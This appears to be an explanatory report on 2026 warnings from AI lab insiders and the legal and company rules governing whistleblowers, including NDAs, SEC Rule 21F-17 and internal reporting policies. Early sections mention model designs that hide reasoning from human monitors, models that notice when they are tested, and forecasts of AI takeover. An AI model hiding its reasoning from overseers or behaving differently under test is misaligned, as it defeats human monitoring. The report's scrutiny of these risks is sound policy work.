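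Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety-case work, and the letter credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the July statement used. They wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, both of which had been normal at OpenAI until then.

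Their main technical concern was that new model designs could hide a model's reasoning from people. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Some AI company staff had discussed designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide the reasoning. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused, and the company began looking for the leaker.

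Security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything confidential. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak said on X that talking to METR was his job, Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

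OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it did not describe, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* printed the full statement. Wang wrote on X that anyone still at the company who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

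Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the messages may have disappeared, the investigation file belongs to OpenAI, and the three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. But OpenAI did not dispute the danger, and in the same statement it agreed that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Readers can therefore take the technical warning seriously without knowing who is right in the employment dispute.

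| Who and when | Position | Main claim | Basis in their own experience | What it cost them | Employer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, February | Led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | The world is in peril from several linked crises, AI among them | Worked on bioterrorism defences but described no incident | His job | None reported |
| Alex Turner, July and October | Alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | Pentagon contract lacks binding limits; one-in-three chance of AI takeover | Proposed alternative contract terms himself | His job | Google says it still opposes the uses he fears |
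| "Pacing the Frontier" signers, July | More than 1,100 staff, including executives | Capabilities may outrun human control; build the means to slow down | Varies; few describe what they saw | Probably little | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed; Meta declined to comment |
| Jacob Coxon, September and October | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Companies are racing towards systems that could kill everyone | Models that notice tests; AI-written code that staff barely check | His job and unvested Anthropic equity | Anthropic promised more testing and interest in pacing |
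| Evan Hubinger, September | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade; no plan yet for superintelligence | Responsible for the research in question | Nothing known; still employed when he wrote | Same statement as for Coxon |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, October | Left OpenAI in 2024 | Companies are getting worse at spotting misaligned AI | Little that is recent | Risked his vested equity in 2024 but kept it | OpenAI's witness stressed its commitment to safety |
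| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October | Safety researchers at OpenAI | Models' reasoning may become unreadable; staff are afraid to speak | Worked on monitoring models and, in two cases, on the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI had already dismissed them | Breach of trust, not retaliation |

### What the speakers saw and what they predicted

Coxon's testimony included both a firsthand observation and a forecast. He had recently worked at two of the companies, and he said that staff no longer check AI-written code carefully. An auditor could test that claim against the companies' code-review records. He also said that humanity would probably lose control of AI, which is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. His work on pretraining helps him make such a forecast, but he cannot observe those future systems any more than an outside expert can.

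Most of the factual claims are less dramatic than the forecasts and easier to use. Turner's claim about the Pentagon contract concerns dates and documents that Google holds, but in its published reply Google addressed its policies on weapons and surveillance instead. Kokotajlo's remark about how many days OpenAI took to notice the attack is also a factual claim, but he had left the company two years earlier, so on that point he is an informed commentator rather than a witness.

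Anonymous accounts are harder to use. A letter to Altman from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) repeated an unnamed OpenAI staffer's remark to Time about related incidents inside the company. If the staffer is right, the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated incident. Ordinary readers, unlike a senator, cannot ask OpenAI for its incident records to check the claim.

Hubinger's most valuable statement was probably that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, rather than the 10% figure that made the headlines. His job is to find a way to align more capable systems, so he is describing the present state of work he leads. The admission also embarrasses his employer. He could be too pessimistic about research in progress, but an outsider would need a strong reason to think that Anthropic has a plan its head of alignment science doesn't know about.

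Coxon said that the people building AI *believe* it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This sentence, his most famous, is a factual claim about what those people believe, though many read it as a forecast. Hubinger confirmed this about himself and wrote "we", although his own estimate covered a decade, not the few years to 2030. The July letter offers weaker support because its signers wrote about losing control and never mentioned extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi, who admired the letter, counted that omission among the reasons so many people could sign it. Citing the letter as a thousand predictions of human extinction misuses it.

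Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, then told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. These statements are consistent if he thinks that building superintelligence at this speed is irresponsible however carefully a company follows its own rules, as his other remarks suggest. But in October he went further, calling the companies "extremely reckless" and saying that staff barely checked the code. He may have had OpenAI mostly in mind, or he may not count careless code review as compromising safety to beat a rival. His four months in pretraining also gave him a limited view of how Anthropic oversees its models, so his statement to Axios is only weak evidence that Anthropic did not compromise safety.

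### Are the warnings marketing, or a hoax?

Critics of AI companies have long suspected that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, because it makes the companies' products seem powerful. Coxon anticipated the charge and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true of Anthropic, but he also has OpenAI equity, which might rise in value if a warning made AI seem more powerful. Promoting OpenAI's shares seems an unlikely motive, though, because he accused the company by name of gambling with people's lives and asked for coordination that could include a pause.

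The equity Coxon gave up shows less than the Axios headline suggests. It would have started to vest two months later, and its value is not public. Kokotajlo put far more at risk in 2024, because his OpenAI equity had already vested. Mills contrasts Coxon with other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's departure therefore cost him more than theirs did in one respect, though a 27-year-old with OpenAI equity and three years at two leading companies was in little danger of financial ruin.

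The marketing theory fits the executives better than the people who resigned. Amodei and the other leaders who signed the July letter or backed a slowdown have large stakes in their companies, and a sceptic could argue that an internationally agreed pace would protect those companies from challengers. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale gives 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including the possibility of an existential threat to humanity, according to NDTV. That is weak evidence for either side, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hubinger's reply is also hard to explain as marketing. A company might boast that its technology is dangerously powerful, but it gains little when its head of alignment science tells the public that it does not know how to control the next stage.

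President Trump went further on 14 September, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would bankrupt them. A hoax is a deliberate deception, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that the warnings were sincere. Some people gave up jobs over these beliefs, and others stated them publicly under their own names while still employed. If the regulation would bankrupt the companies, as Trump suggested, their leaders also have a strong financial reason not to ask for it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also dismissed the fears, but there are financial reasons for doubt on both sides, and his company, which sells chips to AI developers, would lose business in a slowdown.

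Personal sacrifice is a good answer to the charge of lying, but sincere people can still be wrong. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago because he expects that humanity may not survive. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* sensibly points out that his choice is evidence of how strongly he believes this but cannot establish that he is right. The same goes for Coxon's equity.

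### Are these people typical?

Even if everyone who spoke was sincere, the public may be hearing mostly from the most frightened researchers. Those who think the danger is small rarely resign over it, and a reassuring post will not reach 100 million views. Bloomberg's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Coxon's statement as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. The series may reflect growing fear among staff, or partly growing interest among editors after a summer of hacking incidents.

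News coverage also makes the group look larger and more uniform than it is. Soares appears in a headline as a former Google engineer, but he has worked on AI alignment for more than a decade and has no inside knowledge of today's companies. News stories often list Sharma with Coxon, but Sharma wrote his letter about several crises and did not predict extinction by AI. The OpenAI engineer's "existential threat" was about jobs. Without these three, the number of recent insiders who publicly put a high probability on human extinction or an AI takeover is much smaller than the coverage implies.

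The July letter is the best reply to the complaint about selection, because most of its signers had not resigned. They worked at rival companies and included people who build models as well as people who study safety. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers from OpenAI alone. But signers also select themselves, and their number is weak evidence of typical opinion unless we know how many staff saw the letter and declined to sign. Some signers doubted that pacing would work. The letter therefore shows that worry about losing control is common and respectable inside these companies, up to the highest level, but not how severe the typical worry is. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be more informative than another letter.

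Selection also works in the opposite direction. People who think the work is unacceptably dangerous may never apply for the jobs, and those who take them have money, friendships and years of effort invested in the belief that it will turn out well. Others may share Coxon's fears but keep quiet to protect their careers. Korbak said after his dismissal that former colleagues were telling him they were afraid to raise safety concerns. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

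The warnings are also not independent of one another. Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo all pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Coxon learned what most alarmed him about it from a public report. Listeners should not count their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence. It is better to ask what each person adds from their own work, which is now rather little for Kokotajlo and a lot for Hubinger.

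### Forecasts that nobody can check

The forecasts concern different events, so they are hard to compare and averaging them would be meaningless. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Turner gave about a one in three chance of an AI takeover, which some people might survive. Coxon gave a more than 50% chance of a loss of human control "on the current path", which allows for a change of course. Soares put the chance of extinction in less than a decade at more than 50%.

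They are also personal estimates with no track record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can check whether it rains on about ten of them. Extinction can happen only once, so Hubinger's figure can't be checked this way. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute it, and after extinction nobody would be left to assess it. Turner argues that fame does not make someone a good forecaster, and points to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared fear of killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The point is fair, but it applies equally to Turner, because expertise in alignment does not show that someone can predict the fate of civilisation.

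One reply is that the decision may not depend on the exact figure. If the chance of killing all 8 billion or so people alive were only 1%, the expected loss would still be 80 million lives. Dwyer's answer to the Council used similar reasoning. But this argument works only if the 1% has some basis. A person can attach a small probability to almost any disaster, and someone who thinks the true figure for AI is one in a million will not be persuaded by a calculation that assumes 1%.

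The large forecasts rest on smaller ones that auditors with access to the companies could check within a few years. Coxon predicted that companies under pressure would skip steps in overseeing their models. Kokotajlo expects that some of today's safety fixes will turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". Balesni feared that developers would move to designs whose reasoning people cannot read. If all three predictions came true, the larger fears would be better supported, though still far from proved.

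Dwyer told the Council that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. By that standard, the developer has to show that its next model is controllable, and critics do not need to produce a credible probability of extinction. Hubinger speaks for a different company and was talking about superintelligence rather than the next model. But if he is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, the company could not make that case for it today.

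## What must a researcher keep secret, and is there ever a duty to speak?

Researchers at frontier developers sign contracts when they join and sometimes again when they leave. These contracts can forbid them to reveal what they know, criticise the company, mention the agreement or take a dispute to court. The contracts also set the rules for equity. US law limits each of these terms differently. It protects someone who takes evidence of lawbreaking to an official much more than someone who warns the public about a lawful danger.

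### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement forbids staff to reveal their employer's confidential information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines that information in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) broadly enough to include trade secrets, procedures and "other internal or proprietary matters". An alarming test result would usually qualify, as would the minutes of a meeting that dismissed it. A researcher's opinion that AI might kill everyone would not, which may help explain why so many of the 2026 warnings were general.

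Courts usually enforce these agreements, but federal agencies regard them as void where they stop people from reporting lawbreaking to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, took this position in a 2023 memo. But its officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with investigations because of their agreements. Others talked to the FTC only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

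A company can also sue under trade-secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from such a suit to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal but, as Wilson and colleagues point out, not disclosures to the press, the public or a competitor.

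The immunity has other limits that matter for catastrophic risk. It does not cover an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but doesn't suspect a violation of law. It mentions only trade-secret law, not breach of contract, and it does not excuse breaking into files to get the evidence. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let a company's suit proceed against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

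Wilson and colleagues argue that whistleblowers often don't need to reveal trade secrets. A company's method of testing a model might be a trade secret if it gives the company an advantage over its rivals, but a finding that the model is dangerous may not be. This distinction is more useful against a trade-secret claim than against a claim for breach of contract, because a non-disclosure agreement can cover the finding even if it isn't a trade secret.

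### Non-disparagement and secrecy about the agreement

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Kelsey Piper, who exposed OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, noted that a former employee might have broken the agreement by telling a friend that the company's latest public paper was poor, according to Whistleblower Network News.

OpenAI's agreement also required people to keep its terms secret "now and forever" and made them liable for all damages that a breach might cause the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that quotes this wording, is named after a way around such secrecy. Only people who had not signed were free to say whether they had, so outsiders could draw conclusions from who stayed silent.

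Federal labour law restricts these clauses for some workers. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 workers it was dismissing severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board held that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful, because it asked workers to give up their right to act together over their working conditions. Most private-sector employees have that right, whether or not they have a union.

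A researcher would be unwise to rely on *McLaren Macomb*. Labour law excludes supervisors, and many of the people who know most about a model's dangers lead teams. It is also doubtful whether a warning about human extinction concerns working conditions, although a complaint about overworked safety testers might. The Board's positions change as presidents appoint new members, and *McLaren Macomb* itself overturned two decisions from 2020. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning.

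California has a firmer rule. Since 2022, its Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using non-disparagement clauses in exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and GAO notes that any such clause must include this exception. The Act covers only conduct that an employee has reason to believe is unlawful, so an employer can still forbid a departing researcher to call its lawful plans reckless.

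### Forced arbitration

An arbitration clause requires an employee to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually out of public view. The Federal Arbitration Act makes most of these clauses enforceable, and in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) the Supreme Court allowed employers to require workers to bring claims individually. Staff who suffer the same treatment may therefore never learn about one another. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem at Boeing, where whistleblowers who had each seen safety hazards did not know about one another and could not present a full account of the company's negligence.

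An arbitration clause does not stop an employee from reporting to an agency, and it does not bind the agency. Congress has also exempted some retaliation claims from such clauses, including claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the pending AI whistleblower bills would exempt retaliation claims by AI staff too.

Arbitration can let a company enforce a non-disparagement clause quickly. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, published a memoir critical of the company. Meta invoked the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and a day after publication an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not depend on whether the book was true. The book still sold well, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month, but few researchers would find her experience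 encouraging.

### Equity that the company controls

A company can use equity as leverage by cancelling it or by stopping its owner from selling it. Unvested equity is easier to cancel. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court let a company keep the unvested shares of an employee who had resigned, because he had not yet earned them. To take back vested equity, a company generally needs contract terms that allow it, such as those OpenAI threatened to use before 2024.

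Excluding a researcher from a tender offer is less visible, because she keeps her shares but can't sell them. No general US rule requires a private company to include everyone. If she sues for retaliation, she has to show why the company left her out and what it cost her. Sayidali and colleagues, discussing the pending bills, warn that a court might consider the value of a private company's equity too speculative. The company loses much of this leverage once its shares trade publicly.

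### Rule 21F-17

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, can make merely imposing a silencing agreement a violation, which is why OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on it in 2024. The rule bars anyone from hindering a person who wants to report a suspected breach of securities law to the agency's staff, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It exempts agreements that protect certain communications between lawyers and clients.

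The rule begins with the words "No person", so it could seemingly apply to anyone, as Bishop notes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*. This matters for AI because several frontier developers have grown very large as private companies. In 2023 the SEC used the rule to fine Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, over its separation agreements.

In the financial year 2024 the SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule, double the previous year's number, according to Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm. The largest penalty was $18 million, in a case mainly about clients rather than employees. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that the bank had asked retail clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it paid them more than $1,000 to settle a complaint. Under the agreements, clients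 could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact the agency themselves.

A May 2026 case is closer to what an AI company might face. About 148 departing staff of the retailer Foot Locker had signed agreements that let them talk to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so, a term that OpenAI's whistleblowers also complained about in 2024. Foot Locker had removed the wording before the SEC contacted it, and the agency did not need to show that it had deterred anyone. The company still paid $148,000, about $1,000 per agreement, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). A fine of that size would be negligible for a frontier developer.

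It is uncertain how vigorously the SEC will enforce the rule. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mentions no cases under it, and the law firm Debevoise wrote in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) that the agency had given such cases less emphasis. The Foot Locker case followed two months later and was the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. Troutman adds that every company in these cases has settled, so no court has yet decided whether the disputed wording impedes whistleblowers.

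The rule also protects only an individual's communication with the SEC about securities law. A company can comply by adding a sentence that permits such reports and still forbid its researchers to tell anyone else that a model is dangerous.

### Why unenforceable agreements still deter people

GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations, including Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can discourage disclosures. They said courts would probably not enforce the broadest agreements, but employees may not know this and may stay silent for fear of breaking them. Some also said that employees fear a costly legal battle, and one said that being blacklisted across the field is worse than retaliation by the current employer.

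Sayidali and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they write that GAO "found" that sweeping agreements chill reporting even when they are unenforceable. GAO collected informed opinions, several of them from groups that help whistleblowers, and did not measure how many people stayed silent. The FTC officials' accounts are better evidence because they describe people who refused to cooperate. Nobody knows how large the effect is among AI researchers.

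The expected cost of speaking could be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher has $3 million in vested equity and $500,000 in other savings. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will find a way to take the equity if she speaks, which is an expected loss of $150,000. Legal advice costs her $20,000. She also sees a 10% chance of a dispute that would cost $300,000 in fees, which adds $30,000 and brings the total expected cost to $200,000.

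Now suppose her lawyer tells her that the clause is almost certainly void, and she cuts her estimate of losing the equity to 1%. The expected loss of equity falls to $30,000, but the legal costs do not change, so speaking would still cost her an expected $80,000. The benefit of a safer model would go mostly to other people.

Even these figures understate the problem, because losing nearly everything is worse than losing the same amount in small pieces. Economists often model this by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, she would pay about $325,000 to eliminate the 5% risk, more than twice the expected loss of $150,000, and about $67,000 to eliminate the 1% risk.

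Rewards can offset the cost of reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. A 10% chance of a $1 million award would be worth $100,000 on average, enough to cover the researcher's $80,000 cost, although a cautious person might still stay silent. Making staff give up awards can therefore deter them almost as effectively as forbidding them to talk. The SEC offers no award for reporting a danger that breaks no securities law.

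### The companies' case for secrecy

Frontier developers have secrets worth protecting. A rival that learned how a company trains its models could save years of work, and a foreign state that stole a finished model would also escape any safeguards its developer had placed on it. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. OpenAI says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cites national security as a reason to forbid revealing secrets. AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information.

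People worried about catastrophic risk have reason to take protecting company secrets seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, complained that the company's secrets were too easy to steal. Leaked methods could also help rivals move faster in a race that many of the 2026 signers wanted to slow.

Wilson and colleagues reply that there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets, and that staff can give sensitive evidence to officials without giving it to competitors. The first point is weaker, because few earlier whistleblowers worked with anything as valuable and easy to copy as a frontier model.

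The risk of theft justifies strict confidentiality for code, training methods and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The risk of theft does not justify banning criticism based on public facts or keeping the agreement itself secret, because those terms protect the company's reputation rather than its technology.

Deciding what to keep secret is hardest when the confidential information describes the danger itself. If a new design hides a model's reasoning from human monitors, outsiders can't judge the risk without knowing something about the design, which the company may reasonably want to keep from its rivals. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had proposed that companies avoid such designs. By his written account, reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question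 the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, a researcher whose job includes talking to outside experts needs to know in advance what she may tell them.

### What the companies' agreements contain now

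None of the leading developers appears to publish its standard employment contract, so outsiders learn about its terms from policies, leaks and the behaviour of former employees.

**OpenAI** has described its terms most fully, mainly under pressure from the press. In May 2024 it promised not to take away vested equity and to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers, Quartz reported. CNBC reported the following month that former staff could sell as much as current staff in tender offers. Both groups must still keep company information confidential, except in disclosures that the law protects. Jacob Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which suggests that it has kept its word so far.

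Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It said it would stop using them and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 added that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. These promises are in company documents that Anthropic can rewrite. Coxon's resignation suggests that the company tolerates public criticism, but he said little about its technology.

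*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that employees at Google DeepMind's London offices were increasingly frustrated with legally binding secrecy. They want to be free to discuss AI risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Because they object to non-disclosure, a promise like OpenAI's to drop non-disparagement clauses would not satisfy them.

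Much less is public about **Meta** and **SpaceXAI**. The Wynn-Williams case shows that Meta has put non-disparagement and arbitration clauses in severance agreements and is willing to enforce them. But her agreement dates from 2017 and may differ from what Meta's AI researchers sign today.

### Is there a duty to speak?

The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, requires members to report signs of risks in a system that might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to "blow the whistle" under the code, though it warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Members must normally respect confidentiality, except when they have evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. They should disclose that evidence only to appropriate authorities.

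The code therefore covers lawful dangers, which most whistleblower statutes do not. But it has little force, because researchers can build frontier models without joining the ACM, and the society can do little more to members than expel them. A civil engineer who conceals a danger might lose the licence she needs to practise, but AI researchers have no such licence. The code also gives little protection to someone who follows it. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code might sometimes limit an employer's freedom to dismiss, but the doctor who brought the case lost.

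US law imposes no general duty on employees to report danger. Concealing a federal felony is a crime, but courts require an active step to hide it, so silence alone isn't enough. Some groups have reporting duties, such as doctors who suspect child abuse, but AI researchers do not. The new duties to report serious AI incidents in California and the European Union fall on companies. California's may not last. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would stop states from requiring incident reports.

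A subpoena can create a legal duty to speak, because a private contract generally cannot excuse a witness from giving evidence a court or legislature has lawfully demanded. Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to the New York City Council under subpoena, while Coxon volunteered. A researcher who wants to talk but fears a lawsuit may therefore welcome a subpoena.

Employers also impose a duty to report concerns internally. OpenAI (2024) told staff that they had "a responsibility to speak up" about suspected misconduct, and in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) it still expects them to tell the company about conduct that might violate its policies. An OpenAI researcher can therefore have a duty to report a problem to the company while her contract bars her from telling almost anyone else.

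Whether she has a moral duty to go further depends partly on what she knows. In a well-known test from the 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George argued that going public is permissible if the company's product threatens serious harm and the employee has told her superiors and exhausted the internal channels. He thought it became obligatory only if she also had documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking would bring about the necessary change.

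By this test, a researcher with only a forecast of extinction may speak but has no duty to, because her evidence would not convince an impartial observer. A researcher with test results showing that a model about to go on sale can help build a biological weapon comes much closer to having a duty to speak. But those results are confidential, and if the release is lawful, the trade-secret immunity may not cover her even if she takes them only to an official.

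## What do AI companies promise staff who raise concerns internally?

A researcher who reports alarming test results to her employer doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement, because the employer is entitled to the information, but she may still lose her job. If the danger she reports involves no illegal conduct, her protection often depends on what the company has promised.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies about twice a year. In the table below, OpenAI's column is based mainly on the policy it issued on 12 January 2026. The other columns are based more on the Institute's scores and on the companies' answers to its surveys, which no outside party has verified. The answers from Google DeepMind and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) date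 from late 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public?** | Yes | Partly: only the policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | No, but Google's code of conduct outlines the channels | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | No |
| **Contractors?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| **Former staff?** | Only where EU law requires it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
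| **Concerns covered** | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of its safety rules; an internal policy covers other concerns | Lawbreaking and poor management of AI risk | Lawbreaking and AI safety concerns; a protocol on catastrophic risk was in development | Broad, but xAI has published few details |
| **Anonymous reports?** | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | No secure two-way channel found | Hotline, but no secure two-way channel found | None found |
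| **Who investigates?** | Compliance, HR, legal or security staff, depending on the concern | The Responsible Scaling Officer received reports under the first published version | A designated function; details not public | Compliance and legal staff | A designated person; details not public |
| **Does the board see reports?** | Sometimes, through two committees | Unclear | Separate route for complaints about executives; the board's role is not public | Unclear; the planned protocol sends reports to two senior managers | Unclear |
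| **Promise against retaliation** | Ban, with discipline up to dismissal | Ban, with specific examples | Ban, with specific examples | Ban, with specific examples | General ban |

OpenAI's omission of former staff matters because people often speak more freely after they leave. In the survey, Anthropic and Meta also said that their policies explicitly cover misleading regulators, the public or outside evaluators about what a model can do, but OpenAI did not select that option.

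### How a report moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's 13-page policy on raising concerns is the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies. The policy separates misconduct, which is mostly breaking the law or company rules, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so it can be about a danger even when no law is broken.

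A researcher worried about a dangerous model would normally go through these steps:

1. She raises the problem in her ordinary work, for example in a launch review. OpenAI prefers this because judging a safety concern often takes a lot of context.
2. If that doesn't work, or she feels uncomfortable doing it, she goes to the Compliance team or uses the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify her. It can send her questions through the line, and she can answer without giving her name.
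3. Compliance reviews her report with people who know the subject.
4. The reviewers may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter. Otherwise they may take it to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises those leaders) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
5. Compliance tells her when the review is over.

Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether the model is safe, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Suppose a tester thinks a safeguard is too weak and wants OpenAI to delay a launch. If the launch team saw her results and chose to go ahead, Compliance could close the case without anyone new judging the safeguard. Even a referral to the Safety Advisory Group might not help her much, because OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group.

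OpenAI sets deadlines for handling reports of misconduct, but not for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns them. An investigator then collects documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some cases, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days later to ask about retaliation. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so the tester would be better off if she could show that someone had knowingly skipped a required test, though she may have no way to know what her colleagues intended.

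The ban on retaliation covers anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It also prohibits subtle retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone. Its wording is broader than most US statutes because the reporter doesn't have to suspect a violation of law, but it may be much weaker in court. AIWI points out that a company policy creates no enforceable right unless it does so explicitly, and that US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

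OpenAI also lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. The press is not among those authorities. OpenAI lists media leaks and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as examples of misconduct in the same policy that invites staff to raise concerns. A researcher who consults an outside expert over an unapproved messaging app could therefore be committing misconduct.

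### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own rules

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for testing and safeguarding more capable models. When the reporting policy was first published, AIWI noted that staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models seemed able to use it too. In 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had also updated the policy to match version 3.0 of the RSP.

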